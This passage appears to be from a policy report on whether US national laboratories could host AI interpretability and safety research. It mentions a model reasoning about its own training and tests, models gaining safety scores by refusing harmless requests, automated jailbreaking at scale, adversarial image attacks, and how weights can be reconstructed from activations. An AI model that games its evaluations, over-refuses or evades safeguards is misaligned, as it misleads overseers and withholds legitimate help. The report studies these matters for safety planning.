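Interpretability methods have moved in both directions between open and proprietary models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the same basic technique on three Claude models and on Gemma. Anthropic's "Jacobian lens" shows the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version with public code and a demonstration on the open model Qwen3.6-27B. According to the research summary *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026*, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already use probes in their safeguards. Both companies first run a probe that takes little compute, then send suspicious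 cases to a language model for closer review.

A method that transfers between models still needs adjusting for each one. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their tool on a later layer of the deliberately flawed model, the descriptions no longer mentioned the scoring system, though they did mention specific biases. A team that found the right layer in Gemma couldn't assume that the corresponding layer in Claude would work.

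There is less evidence on findings. Zhou and colleagues compared six models, but all were open. They identified the experts that held an unusually large share of a subject's neurons, and measured how much more often the router chose those experts for that subject than for others. It chose them more often in all six models, but the difference ranged from under 4 percentage points to 26. A researcher who had studied only one of the models would have correctly predicted the direction of the difference in the others, but might have been badly wrong about its size.

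Højmark and Newman's best guess is that GLM-5.3's reasoning about its training grew out of "metagaming", which is reasoning about how one is being tested or scored. OpenAI observed elaborate metagaming in one of its own closed models after reinforcement learning, and found it hard to tell whether the model thought it was in a test. This makes GLM-5.3 look less unusual, but OpenAI's observation concerns the suspected precursor, so it doesn't show that closed models reason about their training as GLM-5.3 does.

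Open models are also capable enough to be informative. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build complete software exploits on its own, an ability that Anthropic had first announced in a closed model five months earlier.

The pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the companies knows whether Goodfire's results hold for models with secret architectures, but expects at least some of the work to transfer. The Information reports in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. This suggests OpenAI hopes the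 work will transfer, but interest is not a measurement of whether it does.

A public programme could develop and test methods on open models and reasonably expect companies to be able to use those methods. It could not certify a closed model by studying open ones, because checking a company's claim that its model has no hidden goals, for example, requires examining that model.

### Is computing what holds the field back?

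Anthropic has far more computing than a university, and its interpretability team spent years trying to explain neural networks completely. In December 2026 Lindsey announced that the team now prioritizes work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar, earlier pivot by Google DeepMind's team, from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly.

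After this, it would be hard to argue that the field lacks only a big computer. But difficulty was only part of Anthropic's reasoning. Lindsey also mentions the need to investigate real incidents, including AI systems that attacked other people's computers, and to catch bad behaviour that a model doesn't put into words. A team with such urgent work may set aside a long-term project it still considers possible. Cammarata, looking at neurons, thinks the outlook for that project is much better than people feared.

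Interpretability studies need sound statistics as well as computing. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) took the title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* from a brain-scanning experiment in which standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. They note that probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. More computing would produce such explanations faster, so researchers need to test each finding against explicit alternatives, such as the same analysis on a random network. A single control of this kind roughly doubles the computing needed, and it has to be included in the study's design.

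Sparse autoencoders show the risk of buying equipment for one method. Bushnaq estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) that replacing a layer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually worsened a model's text prediction to about the level of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing. Autoencoders have changed since then, but their poor results in the 2026 audit suggest that the problem remains. If a laboratory had planned a machine around giant autoencoders in 2023 and taken DOE's usual several years to buy it, the machine might have arrived just as researchers were losing interest in the method.

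The shift toward text both strengthens and weakens the case for a public programme. Probes and single-neuron studies need little compute, but a text translator requires training copies of the whole model, so outsiders applying this approach, which Anthropic finds tractable, to large models would run short of memory. However, some of Anthropic's current work concerns incidents with its own closed models, which outsiders could not investigate without the company's consent, no matter how many GPUs they had at Oak Ridge.

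### One node, many nodes and repeated training

For an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, the experiments differ greatly in how much of Lux they would occupy:

| Question | Experiment | Lux nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model recognise tests, and does this affect its refusals? | Fit a probe or find neurons, then change the activations | 1 |
| Has unlearning removed dangerous knowledge? | Compare neurons before and after, one version at a time | 1 |
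| Can auditors find a planted fault? | Retrain all the weights, then examine the result | 8 to 10 for the retraining |
| What is the model representing when nobody knows what to look for? | Train a text translator | at least 12 |

A university that can rent or borrow a comparable machine could run the single-node experiments itself, so a national laboratory would mainly save it money and engineering time. The argument for using a laboratory is stronger for the larger experiments further down the table, although even a dozen nodes is a small part of Lux.

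Studying how a fault arises requires copies of the model saved during training, because a finished model contains no record of the order in which it learned things. Zhou and colleagues could follow neurons through training only in three families of fully open models, whose developers publish such copies. Early in training, the ranking of neurons by importance kept changing, with median correlations of 0.84 to 0.94 between one saved copy and the next. In the later stages, when developers teach a model to follow instructions, the correlations were above 0.99. Those stages seem to use existing neurons, although a small change in ranking could still accompany a large change in behaviour.

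For the same reason, Højmark and Newman want researchers to look for update-aware reasoning throughout training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. To confirm that a pressure has this effect, a team has to change that one pressure, train again and compare the results, preferably several times, since two runs can differ by chance. An open-weight release usually includes only the finished model. A laboratory that trained a family of mid-sized models, varied the training and published every saved copy would give outside researchers material they cannot get by downloading Kimi K3.1 Pro.

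## The laboratories' record: what they have tested and published

Three private organisations, Anthropic, Goodfire and Apollo Research, did much of the recent research on how language models work and misbehave. Judging by their public work, the national laboratories have done more to test AI than to explain it. Their work falls into four kinds: misuse testing; security testing, which looks for ways to manipulate a model or extract private data from it; research on whether scientists can rely on AI; and interpretability or alignment research.

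### Testbeds for chips and for models

The Department of Energy (DOE) had testbeds long before President Biden's 2023 executive order required it to build some for AI safety. The older testbeds are computers for trying out new hardware, and they range from a single processor to several hundred nodes. The department's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* reports that seven laboratories have dedicated AI testbeds, and most of its examples are chips. Sandia, for instance, has a board of processors that imitate the brain's neurons.

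DOE teams also use the testbeds for red-teaming, and DOE lets several other agencies use them. They look for risks including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and harm to the economy. Some testbeds are open to outside researchers, and others hold classified data. DOE doesn't name the models its teams have tested or report what they found. It points to more than three million published papers, reports and other items, but these cover everything DOE does, so the total can't be used to measure its AI safety research.

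### A classifier for nuclear questions

The best-documented misuse work is a joint project between NNSA and Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported in August 2025 that the two had been working for over a year on ways to deploy Claude safely in top-secret settings. They had now built a classifier, a separate AI system that labels conversations about nuclear subjects as harmful or benign. Anthropic describes the process roughly like this:

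1. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment.
2. NNSA wrote a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation from an ordinary one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it.
3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
4. Anthropic generated test prompts from NNSA's examples and ran the classifier on them. NNSA checked the results, and the two repeated the cycle.

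NNSA and Anthropic tested the classifier on invented prompts because NNSA could not reveal its secrets and Anthropic would not hand over its users' conversations. The test set had more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop. The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful ones and flagged none of the benign ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent.

These figures also reveal the make-up of the test. If a share *p* of the prompts was harmful and the only errors were missed ones, then

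$$1 - p\,(1 - 0.948) = 0.962, \qquad p \approx 0.73$$

Of the 300 prompts, about 220 were harmful and 80 were benign. The classifier raised no false alarms on the benign prompts, which is encouraging, but a classifier that wrongly flags 3 percent of benign prompts would still have about a 9 percent chance of getting the same result.

Harmful prompts are also much rarer in real traffic than in a test made up mostly of them. Suppose a classifier catches 95 percent of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1 percent of benign ones. Given 100,000 benign nuclear conversations and 100 harmful ones, it would flag about 1,000 benign conversations and 95 harmful ones, so fewer than one flag in ten would be correct.

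Anthropic tried the classifier on part of Claude's traffic, where it wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about news from the Middle East. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's red team, whose members did not know it was running. Anthropic says the classifier performed well in deployment but gives no error rates for real conversations.

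This project is good evidence that DOE has people AI companies need because they know which nuclear questions are dangerous. It is much weaker evidence for using DOE's supercomputers, because Anthropic built the classifier, and the classifier analyzes conversations rather than activations.

### The TRAINS taskforce

In November 2024 the AI Safety Institute formed an interagency taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health, and DOE and ten of its laboratories among the founding members. They were to develop new tests and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises on subjects including nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks and critical infrastructure.

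Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, in Washington state, sent Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, the leader of its generative AI programme, to the Testing Risks of AI for National Security Taskforce. In the laboratory's *PNNL Joins the Testing Risks of AI for National Security Taskforce* (2024), Baweja describes the taskforce as a chance to evaluate models before companies deploy them.

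TRAINS continued after the administration that created it left office, which suggests that demand for the laboratories' expertise does not depend on one president. CAISI now leads the taskforce, which had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026. But joining it does not show that a laboratory has produced research results, and neither announcement describes which tests a laboratory would run.

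### Attacking models at Oak Ridge

Oak Ridge National Laboratory has a centre for security testing, the Center for Artificial Intelligence Security Research (CAISER). The laboratory's *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence* lists work on language models as well as satellite images, drones, cyber defence and the monitoring of nuclear proliferation. The centre has partnered with the Department of Homeland Security, the Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA.

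*Lantern* (Young, Brogan and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the laboratories' tools, which lets a user tailor an attack to a single image. The user chooses an attack, adjusts its settings, marks which part of the image it may change, and sees the result immediately. Researchers usually measure an attack by running it on thousands of images and counting the successes, but a real attacker may need to fool a system only once and can tailor the attack to one picture.

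In their first example, Young and colleagues try to make an image classifier mistake a minivan for a sports car by changing only the area around the bumper. They use projected gradient descent, which repeats a small step many times:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t))\big)$$

Here *x* is the image, and *L* is low when the model is confident that the image shows a sports car. The gradient ∇*L* indicates how to change each pixel to make that answer more likely, α is the step size, and Π keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. Young and colleagues call the attack a success but write that the model classified the altered image as a minivan, which is presumably a slip.

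The second example attacks a face-recognition model. With the default settings, an ε above 0.1 made the picture visibly noisy and suspicious. Changing how the attack measures distance between images made it much harder to notice. The two examples demonstrate the tool but are too few to measure how vulnerable either model is.

The attacker needs the model's weights to compute that gradient, and interpretability researchers need them too. The people who run such attacks at Oak Ridge therefore already know how to work with a network's internals. They use this access to find inputs that make the network fail, rather than to study how it reached its answer.

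CAISER's newer tool, Photon, works on a much larger scale. *ORNL Develops Photon Framework to Detect AI Vulnerabilities at Scale* (Jamison, 2026) reported its introduction in March. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Photon framework scales AI vulnerability discovery*, Photon starts with attacks from the scientific literature, refines the ones that work, and also searches for new weaknesses. Many attack programs run at once on separate nodes and share results directly, without a central manager. Photon stops when it can no longer make the model perform worse.

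On Frontier, Photon can try 60,000 "jailbreak" prompts an hour. These prompts are designed to make a model do something its developer has blocked. Photon has kept 1,920 of Frontier's GPUs busy more than 95 percent of the time. At eight GPUs per node, that is 240 nodes, or about 2.4 percent of the machine. If the prompt rate and GPU count describe the same run, each GPU handled about one prompt every two minutes.

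Oak Ridge National Laboratory's announcement about Photon, its automated attack software, is useful evidence that the lab can run large-scale AI tests on AMD chips. Keeping the GPUs fully occupied would not show that the tests found anything, because the jailbreaks could still fail. Oak Ridge does not name the models it tested or report how often the jailbreaks worked. It compares Photon with human red teams, which it thinks could take years to do the same work. A comparison with other automated attack software would have been more informative.

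CAISER's director, Edmon Begoli, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure* that "we still don't fully understand how AI models make decisions". He expected Lantern and Photon to provide some insight into this. They might, since a pattern in a model's failures is a clue to how it works, but researchers would still have to examine the model's activations to explain the pattern.

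### Uploading models to Livermore

In April 2026 Livermore and DOE's cybersecurity office opened Mjölnir, a testbed for AI that helps to plan and run the power grid. Users upload a model and choose from a variety of attacks. The Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) doesn't name the attacks, but it says they aim to manipulate the model's behaviour and to extract private information from it. For example, an attacker might alter sensor readings slightly so that a model misses a fault, or query the model until it outputs a utility's confidential data.

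Mjölnir measures how likely a model is to behave incorrectly or unsafely, how likely it is to expose sensitive data, and how it performs when something has failed or an attacker has compromised it. Because every model can go through the same tests, a utility can see how much more robust one product is than another. DOE announced no results for particular models.

Utilities, vendors, research institutions and other qualified organisations can use the Mjölnir testbed, so it is a small working example of a public laboratory accepting other people's models and running standard experiments on them. These models are probably far less valuable than the weights of Claude or GPT-6, so their owners have less to lose.

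In July, Livermore extended the testbed to language models and AI agents with a system called Stormbreaker. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that ordinary benchmarks change only the model, although a model's performance also depends on its instructions, its tools and the system it is working on. Stormbreaker's users can vary these one at a time, which DOE calls "configuration transfer". For example, they could ask an agent to restore power to a simulated substation, then take away one of its tools and measure how its performance changes. In "limit discovery", they make a task steadily harder until the model fails.

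The Department of Energy says this helps users understand "how and why" a model succeeds. It can show which part of the setup matters, but without the activations, it would not reliably distinguish Model A from Model B in the forged-invoice example.

### Whether scientists can rely on AI

The laboratories want to use AI for research, so they have a practical reason to find out when it gives wrong answers. *CFDLLMBench* (2025), co-written by staff at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado, presents a set of tests for language models in computational fluid dynamics, the simulation of moving liquids and gases. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory also supported the work.

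A 2025 paper from Globus Labs, a research group at the University of Chicago and Argonne, examines neural operators, which are networks that imitate computationally demanding physics simulations. As summarised in Globus Labs' *GLassBox*, Sakarvadia and colleagues found that a neural operator trained on a coarse grid does not work reliably on a finer grid without retraining, as some researchers had hoped it would. The cause is "aliasing", in which detail at one scale shows up falsely at another. Training on several grid sizes greatly reduced the problem. This safety result is useful to anyone designing equipment with such a network, but it has little to do with chatbots.

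*Defining Foundation Models for Computational Science* (2025), which Livermore helped to fund, calls for a clearer and more rigorous definition of a foundation model in this field. At least some people at the laboratories therefore seem to have shared part of Lockwood's complaint that DOE's experts confused small scientific models with enormous general ones.

At Argonne, Chaturvedi, Bergerson and Mallick (2026), in *Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications*, combine reliability with security. They are concerned that someone could trick an AI research assistant into producing false findings or unsafe recommendations, and that general-purpose security tests overlook the dangers specific to science. They propose five AI agents that write better tests together, as described in Argonne National Laboratory's *Making LLMs Safer for Scientific Applications*:

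- an orchestration agent, which coordinates the others and works with human scientists to identify realistic weaknesses
- a domain agent, which supplies scientific concepts and threats
- an adversary agent, which writes the attack prompts
- a refiner agent, which checks whether each prompt is scientifically plausible and helps to improve it
- a quality-control agent, which removes duplicates and tries the prompts on several language models

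A prompt that falls short goes back to the relevant agent with feedback until it is good enough. The argument for using five agents is that a single agent would have to be expert, attacker and judge, and these roles conflict. This is plausible, since a model may grade its own attacks too generously. But five copies of the same model might all miss the same things, and a fair test would compare them with a single agent given as much computing time.

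The proposal also includes three layers of defence. One attacks the system continually to find weaknesses, another protects messages between agents, and the third guards against outside threats. In mid-2026 the team was still prototyping both parts, so the framework is a reasoned design that has not yet been tested.

Argonne also builds its own models. *AuroraGPT* (Thakur, 2025) describes a plan to create and evaluate a series of increasingly powerful models for science. The series is intended to produce a scientific assistant, but it could be valuable to safety researchers if Argonne published the copies saved during training.

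Argonne funds AuroraGPT from laboratory-directed research and development, the part of its budget that each laboratory can spend on ideas from its own staff. Oak Ridge funded Lantern the same way. A laboratory director could probably start a small interpretability project with this money, without waiting for DOE to assign it.

### Interpretability and alignment proper

The clearest interpretability work with a laboratory connection also comes from Globus Labs. Its main subject is the attention head. Each attention layer contains many heads, and each one copies certain information from earlier tokens to the current one. In 2023, Sakarvadia and colleagues published Attention Lens, a tool for finding out what an individual head contributes. If *a* is the head's output, the tool learns a matrix *W* that turns it into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary:

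$$s = W a$$

The highest-scoring tokens roughly show what the head is adding. A researcher might find that one head retrieves facts and another continues patterns, or might trace a bias to particular heads.

Scaling this up would take a large machine. Suppose a trillion-parameter model has 60 layers with 64 heads each, activations of 7,168 numbers and a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens. One head's matrix would have about 1.15 billion entries, and the matrices for all 3,840 heads would have

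$$3{,}840 \times 7{,}168 \times 160{,}000 \approx 4.4 \times 10^{12}$$

or over four times as many as the model has parameters. At 16 bytes each, training all of them at once would take about 70 TB, or 31 Lux nodes. A patient team could train them a few at a time on one node.

In a second 2023 paper, Sakarvadia and colleagues applied what the group had learned about attention to questions that need two steps, which language models often struggle to answer. To name the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, for example, a model must first recall France. They inserted the missing information into an attention layer while the model was running, which significantly improved its answers without retraining.

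The experiment is a causal test, so it provides stronger evidence about the mechanism than a probe would. It suggests that the model failed because it had not retrieved the intermediate fact. Its use as a practical repair is limited because somebody has to know which fact is missing. The group has also intervened on attention heads to reduce toxic language. One method identifies the heads that make toxic words more likely, and another removes the toxic part of their output.

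The group's 2024 study of memorisation comes closest to a problem that AI companies face. Models sometimes repeat passages from their training text word for word, and attackers can exploit this to extract private data. Sakarvadia and colleagues compared 17 countermeasures, which either add a penalty during training to discourage memorisation, fine-tune the finished model, or try to make it unlearn the passages.

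Unlearning worked best, especially the group's own method, BalancedSubnet, which removed memorised text while preserving the model's performance. Shone and Dunlap later found that unlearning often seems only to hide knowledge, which is a reason for caution about this result, although memorised passages may be easier to remove than general knowledge.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's work on language models has focused more on evaluation. The lab took part in TrustLLM, a 2024 study that scored models on several aspects of trustworthiness. The lab reports that none of the models was truly trustworthy by the study's standards, and that the best one at identifying stereotypes was right only 65 percent of the time. Some models got high safety scores partly by treating harmless requests as dangerous.

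Bhavya Kailkhura leads work on "Safe and Responsible AI" at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's Data Science Institute. According to the laboratory's *Shaping the future of responsible AI for national security and scientific discovery*, Kailkhura's team develops ways to evaluate and stress-test models, and to align them with "scientific and national security objectives". This aim is narrower than alignment with human values, and it could produce a model that faithfully follows the goals of a weapons programme.

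Some laboratory papers about AI fall outside this record. In *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, a Los Alamos strategy paper without experiments, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue that AI threatens the assumptions behind US defence and that the weapons laboratories must adapt. *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (2025), to which Livermore contributed, is about making models reason better. Its acknowledgments and those of *CFDLLMBench* list computing time from NERSC, so DOE's open machines already support some research on language models.

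### What secrecy may hide

Most of the laboratories' dedicated tools are for security testing, while their misuse testing has had the most direct influence on a company's product. Their reliability papers are the easiest for outsiders to check. Globus Labs published its strongest interpretability papers in 2023 and 2024, but Argonne shares the group with a university, so how much credit Argonne deserves for them is debatable.

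| Kind of work | What is public | What secrecy may hide |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse testing | Accuracy figures for the nuclear classifier, members of TRAINS | Test questions, models' answers, most results |
| Security testing | Lantern's design, Photon's speed, descriptions of Livermore's testbeds | Weaknesses in systems that agencies and utilities use |
| Reliability in science | Papers and benchmarks | Errors in models for weapons research |
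| Interpretability and alignment | Papers on attention and memorisation, TrustLLM | Any study of closed weights on a classified network |

Laboratories also review unclassified papers. Pacific Northwest cleared *CFDLLMBench* for public release, and Livermore gave *Defining Foundation Models for Computational Science* a release number. Such review is routine, and outside scientists who work with a laboratory should expect it. It does not imply that anyone removed secret information.

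Secrecy hides some of the four kinds of work much more than others. If a model gave NNSA's testers accurate advice on building a bomb, they could not publish their questions or its answers, so the public record surely understates misuse testing. A study of why an open-weight model flatters its users would contain no nuclear secrets, and its authors would normally want to publish it, so classification is a poor explanation for any shortage of that kind of research. Classification could hide interpretability work on closed models, such as the OpenAI models on Venado, but public research would gain little from work that outsiders can't read.

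## A case: closed model weights at Los Alamos

In 2025, OpenAI let Los Alamos National Laboratory install one of its closed models on Venado, a supercomputer that now runs on a classified network. This is the best-documented example of a company's private weights on a national laboratory's machine, and it shows that a company will sometimes allow this. But Los Alamos wanted the model as a tool for its own scientists, which takes much narrower permission than studying the model itself.

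### From agreement to launch

OpenAI and Los Alamos had already worked together to assess whether advanced models could help someone create a biological weapon. In October 2024 the laboratory published a report on o1-preview, which OpenAI calls its first reasoning model. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers.

The Venado agreement was announced on January 30, 2025. OpenAI committed in *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) to work with Microsoft to install o1 or a related model on Venado for researchers at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said Venado would move to a classified network.

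The original account of the delivery is in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, by Joshua Keating, who visited Los Alamos in January 2026. Keating writes that OpenAI representatives arrived in May 2025 with armed security, carrying the weights of o3 in locked metal briefcases. He gives no source for the scene, though Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirms that the model was o3. Delivering weights by hand makes sense because the 2 TB of weights in a trillion-parameter model fit on one portable drive, which nobody can intercept over a network.

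The date Venado changed networks is less clear. NNSA (2025) put the move "earlier this year" in its launch announcement of August 28, 2025, whereas Vox dates it to August. If Vox is right, the weights may have spent up to three months on a machine still on an unclassified network, which would make the early part of the arrangement a weaker example of secure custody.

Venado has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper superchips, each of which joins a GPU to a conventional processor, and another 920 superchips without GPUs. At about 2 petaflops per GPU in ordinary 8-bit arithmetic, the machine peaks at roughly 5 exaflops, a quarter of Lux's speed. Vox's figure of 10 exaflops presumably includes the speedup from skipping zeros. If each GPU has 96 GB of fast memory, the smaller of the sizes Nvidia sold, a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits needs at least 21 GPUs, or under 1 percent of the machine. Since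 the chips come from Nvidia, most interpretability software should run on them without much rewriting.

Scientists at the three weapons laboratories use the model like a chatbot from their desktop computers. NNSA cites research on how plutonium ages and on "effective guardrails against biological threats" as examples of the work done on Venado. Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand was overwhelming from the start and that people came to depend on the model surprisingly fast. A year into the partnership, Los Alamos reported that use had increased further.

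### Running the model or looking inside it

OpenAI, NNSA and Los Alamos have not said in their announcements whether laboratory staff may inspect o3's weights or record its activations. The parties have not published the contract, so the public record establishes only that staff may run the model.

The other details suggest that the plan was only to run the model. OpenAI promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" for the nuclear security work, and advice on AI safety from its researchers with security clearances. The company therefore kept some control over what the laboratories do with its model. The cleared researchers could also be among the few people allowed to see both Venado and the inside of o3. If OpenAI wanted an interpretability study on a classified machine, it might already employ people who could start one.

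The weights have to be in Venado's memory for the model to work, so on an ordinary system an administrator could copy them or add code that records activations, even without permission. Some hardware would prevent this by keeping data encrypted everywhere except inside the processor. Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI relies on such encryption, on the contract or on trust.

Obtaining such terms can take a lawsuit. The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and learned that the military had wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates", as Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. A similar request about Venado would run into the Act's exemptions for classified information and trade secrets. The Pentagon's request also suggests that a version adapted for government use may refuse less than the public one, in which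 case a study of its refusals would not apply to the public version.

The weapons laboratories have much more freedom with a model of their own. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025) describes Chandler, a prototype language model that Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore trained together without pooling their data. In each round, each laboratory trained a copy on its own data, then software averaged the three sets of weights and sent the result back for the next round. The laboratories' computing executives had signed a memorandum on how to manage the data and transfer the weights.

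Chandler is evidence that these laboratories can move weights between sites under written rules. It was an easier case than o3, because all three laboratories work for NNSA and none is trying to protect a commercial product from the others. The team is still researching how to keep the model from memorising the shared data. A company's model would face the same risk if a laboratory fine-tuned it on nuclear secrets. The new weights might contain those secrets, so the company could probably never have the weights back.

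### Closed models elsewhere in government

There is little public evidence of more closed models at the laboratories. OpenAI and DOE signed a memorandum in December 2025, which OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes as a framework for sharing information. They left projects to later agreements. In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud environment for secret and restricted data, built with Amazon Web Services. Companies might eventually be able to supply models through it more easily than by delivering them in person, but NNSA presented it as part of modernising its computer systems.

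Los Alamos also wants to build large models itself. In an August factsheet, *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* (2026), the laboratory proposes to train "frontier-class" models on its experimental data, including data from weapons tests. It also aims to evaluate AI's "reliability, safety, and security". The laboratory uses the factsheet to ask for sustained investment and lists a government-affairs adviser as the contact, so the document is better evidence of its aims than of its current work.

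The Defense Department has gone further. In May, DefenseScoop (2026) reported that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, had agreed to put their AI on the department's classified networks. Anthropic was not among them, after a contract dispute over ethical limits on using AI in war and surveillance. According to ExecutiveGov, President Trump had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools.

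That dispute matters for research because a study can take years. In June, parts of the NSA lost access to one of Anthropic's models after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). Nobody can remotely switch off a copy on an isolated machine, but a president could still order a laboratory to stop using it.

### What custody for study would require

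A laboratory that wanted to study a closed model would have to settle several questions that the Venado announcements leave open:

| | Announced for Venado | Needed for a study |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Researchers at the three weapons laboratories | Interpretability researchers, or cleared staff who run experiments for them |
| Approval | OpenAI reviews some use cases | A process in which the company can't veto an awkward question |
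| Internals | No terms announced | The right to record and change activations, and for some studies to retrain the model |
| Publication | No terms announced | A deadline for security and trade-secret review, and narrow grounds for cutting text |
| New versions | No terms announced | Regular deliveries, and permission to keep old versions for comparison |

The machine should have no route to the internet, and only a small group should have direct access to the weights. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes precautions the NSA took against insiders after Edward Snowden copied its files. The agency required two authorised people to approve risky actions, watched staff for unusual behaviour and audited compliance independently. An interpretability team could adopt the same rules, although requiring two people to approve every small experiment would be very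 frustrating.

A company might hope to protect its weights by letting researchers see only activations. This works less well than it sounds. Suppose that one step inside the model multiplies an activation *h* by a matrix of weights *W* to produce *y*, and that each *h* is a list of 7,168 numbers. A researcher records the inputs and outputs for 7,168 tokens and puts them side by side as the columns of two matrices, *H* and *Y*. Then

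$$Y = WH, \qquad W = YH^{-1}$$

provided that the inputs differ enough for *H* to have an inverse. About 15 pages of text could therefore be enough to recover that matrix, apart from rounding errors. Even outsiders with no access to activations have extracted whole chunks of one of OpenAI's models by querying it over the internet, according to AI Frontiers.

A better safeguard is to limit how much data leaves the machine. At 16 bits, the matrix *W* takes up about 103 MB, while *H* and *Y* together take up 206 MB, so smuggling weights out as activations requires twice as much data as copying them directly. A thief could compress a trillion-parameter model to 4 bits per parameter, or 500 GB. If the whole project could export only 1 GB a month, moving that copy out through the permitted channel would take about 42 years.

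The export limit would still allow a good deal of research. A probe for one layer has about 7,000 coefficients and takes 14 kilobytes, and tables of results are also small. But a sparse autoencoder with a million features takes about 29 GB at 16 bits, so the team would have to leave it on the machine and release only selected findings. Other scientists could then check the analysis only by sending in their own experiments. The limit also wouldn't stop somebody from walking out with a drive, so the laboratory would also need guards, searches and two-person rules.

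Without updates, the laboratory would soon be studying an outdated model. Updates would be slow, though, because security would require every new version to arrive by courier or through a tightly controlled transfer system. The company could send a cryptographic fingerprint of the file separately, and the laboratory would recompute it to check that nobody had altered the weights in transit. Staff would then check the accompanying software for malicious code and repeat a standard set of tests. They should also keep the old version so that researchers can compare the two to find out when a fault appeared.

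### How secure the laboratories are

RAND, a policy research organisation, has published a scale for judging how well an AI developer protects its weights. Each level is meant to stop a more capable attacker than the one before:

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and scattershot attacks by more skilled groups |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who spend moderate effort on the target |
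| SL3 | Criminal gangs and malicious insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

An SL5 attacker could have more than 1,000 people working for years. Besides hacking, they might recruit staff, tamper with chips before delivery, or work out details of the model from a building's power use and electromagnetic emissions.

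Placing the laboratories on the scale takes some guesswork, because outsiders can see their rules but not how well those rules work. Frontier probably belongs around SL2, given its many outside users and its administrators' wide access. Venado's classified network has guards, cleared users and isolation from the internet, so SL4 is a reasonable guess. There isn't enough public evidence for SL5, which would require verified supply chains and defences against AI-specific attacks. Some of those defences haven't been invented yet. AI Frontiers expects SL5 to need more security than most of the government's existing secure facilities provide.

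The best argument for giving Los Alamos custody of the weights is that it has kept secrets for longer than any AI company has existed. According to Vox, some of its nuclear data is so sensitive that the laboratory keeps it on physical media instead of an accessible network. Model weights can't have that protection while researchers are using them. Insiders have also breached the laboratory's security before. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there during the war, gave bomb designs to the Soviet Union, and in 2006 police on a drug raid found classified files that a contractor's employee had taken home. Neither case shows how secure the laboratory is today, but both breaches came from people with legitimate access, who are also the main danger in lending weights to researchers.

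Models need different levels of protection. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, told AI Frontiers that SL5 is for projects that a highly capable rival state would make a top priority, and that most staff at an AI company would not need direct access to the weights. The need for protection also declines as a model ages. The best open-weight models are only months behind the closed ones, so a thief who stole the weights of a year-old model would gain little ability that isn't already free to download, though the files might still reveal how the company builds its models.

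A company might be more willing to lend a retired model than its newest one. Researchers could still learn a great deal from a retired model, such as whether methods developed on Kimi or GLM work on a closed model, but they could not tell the public whether the model on sale today is safe.

### Isolation and the shared target

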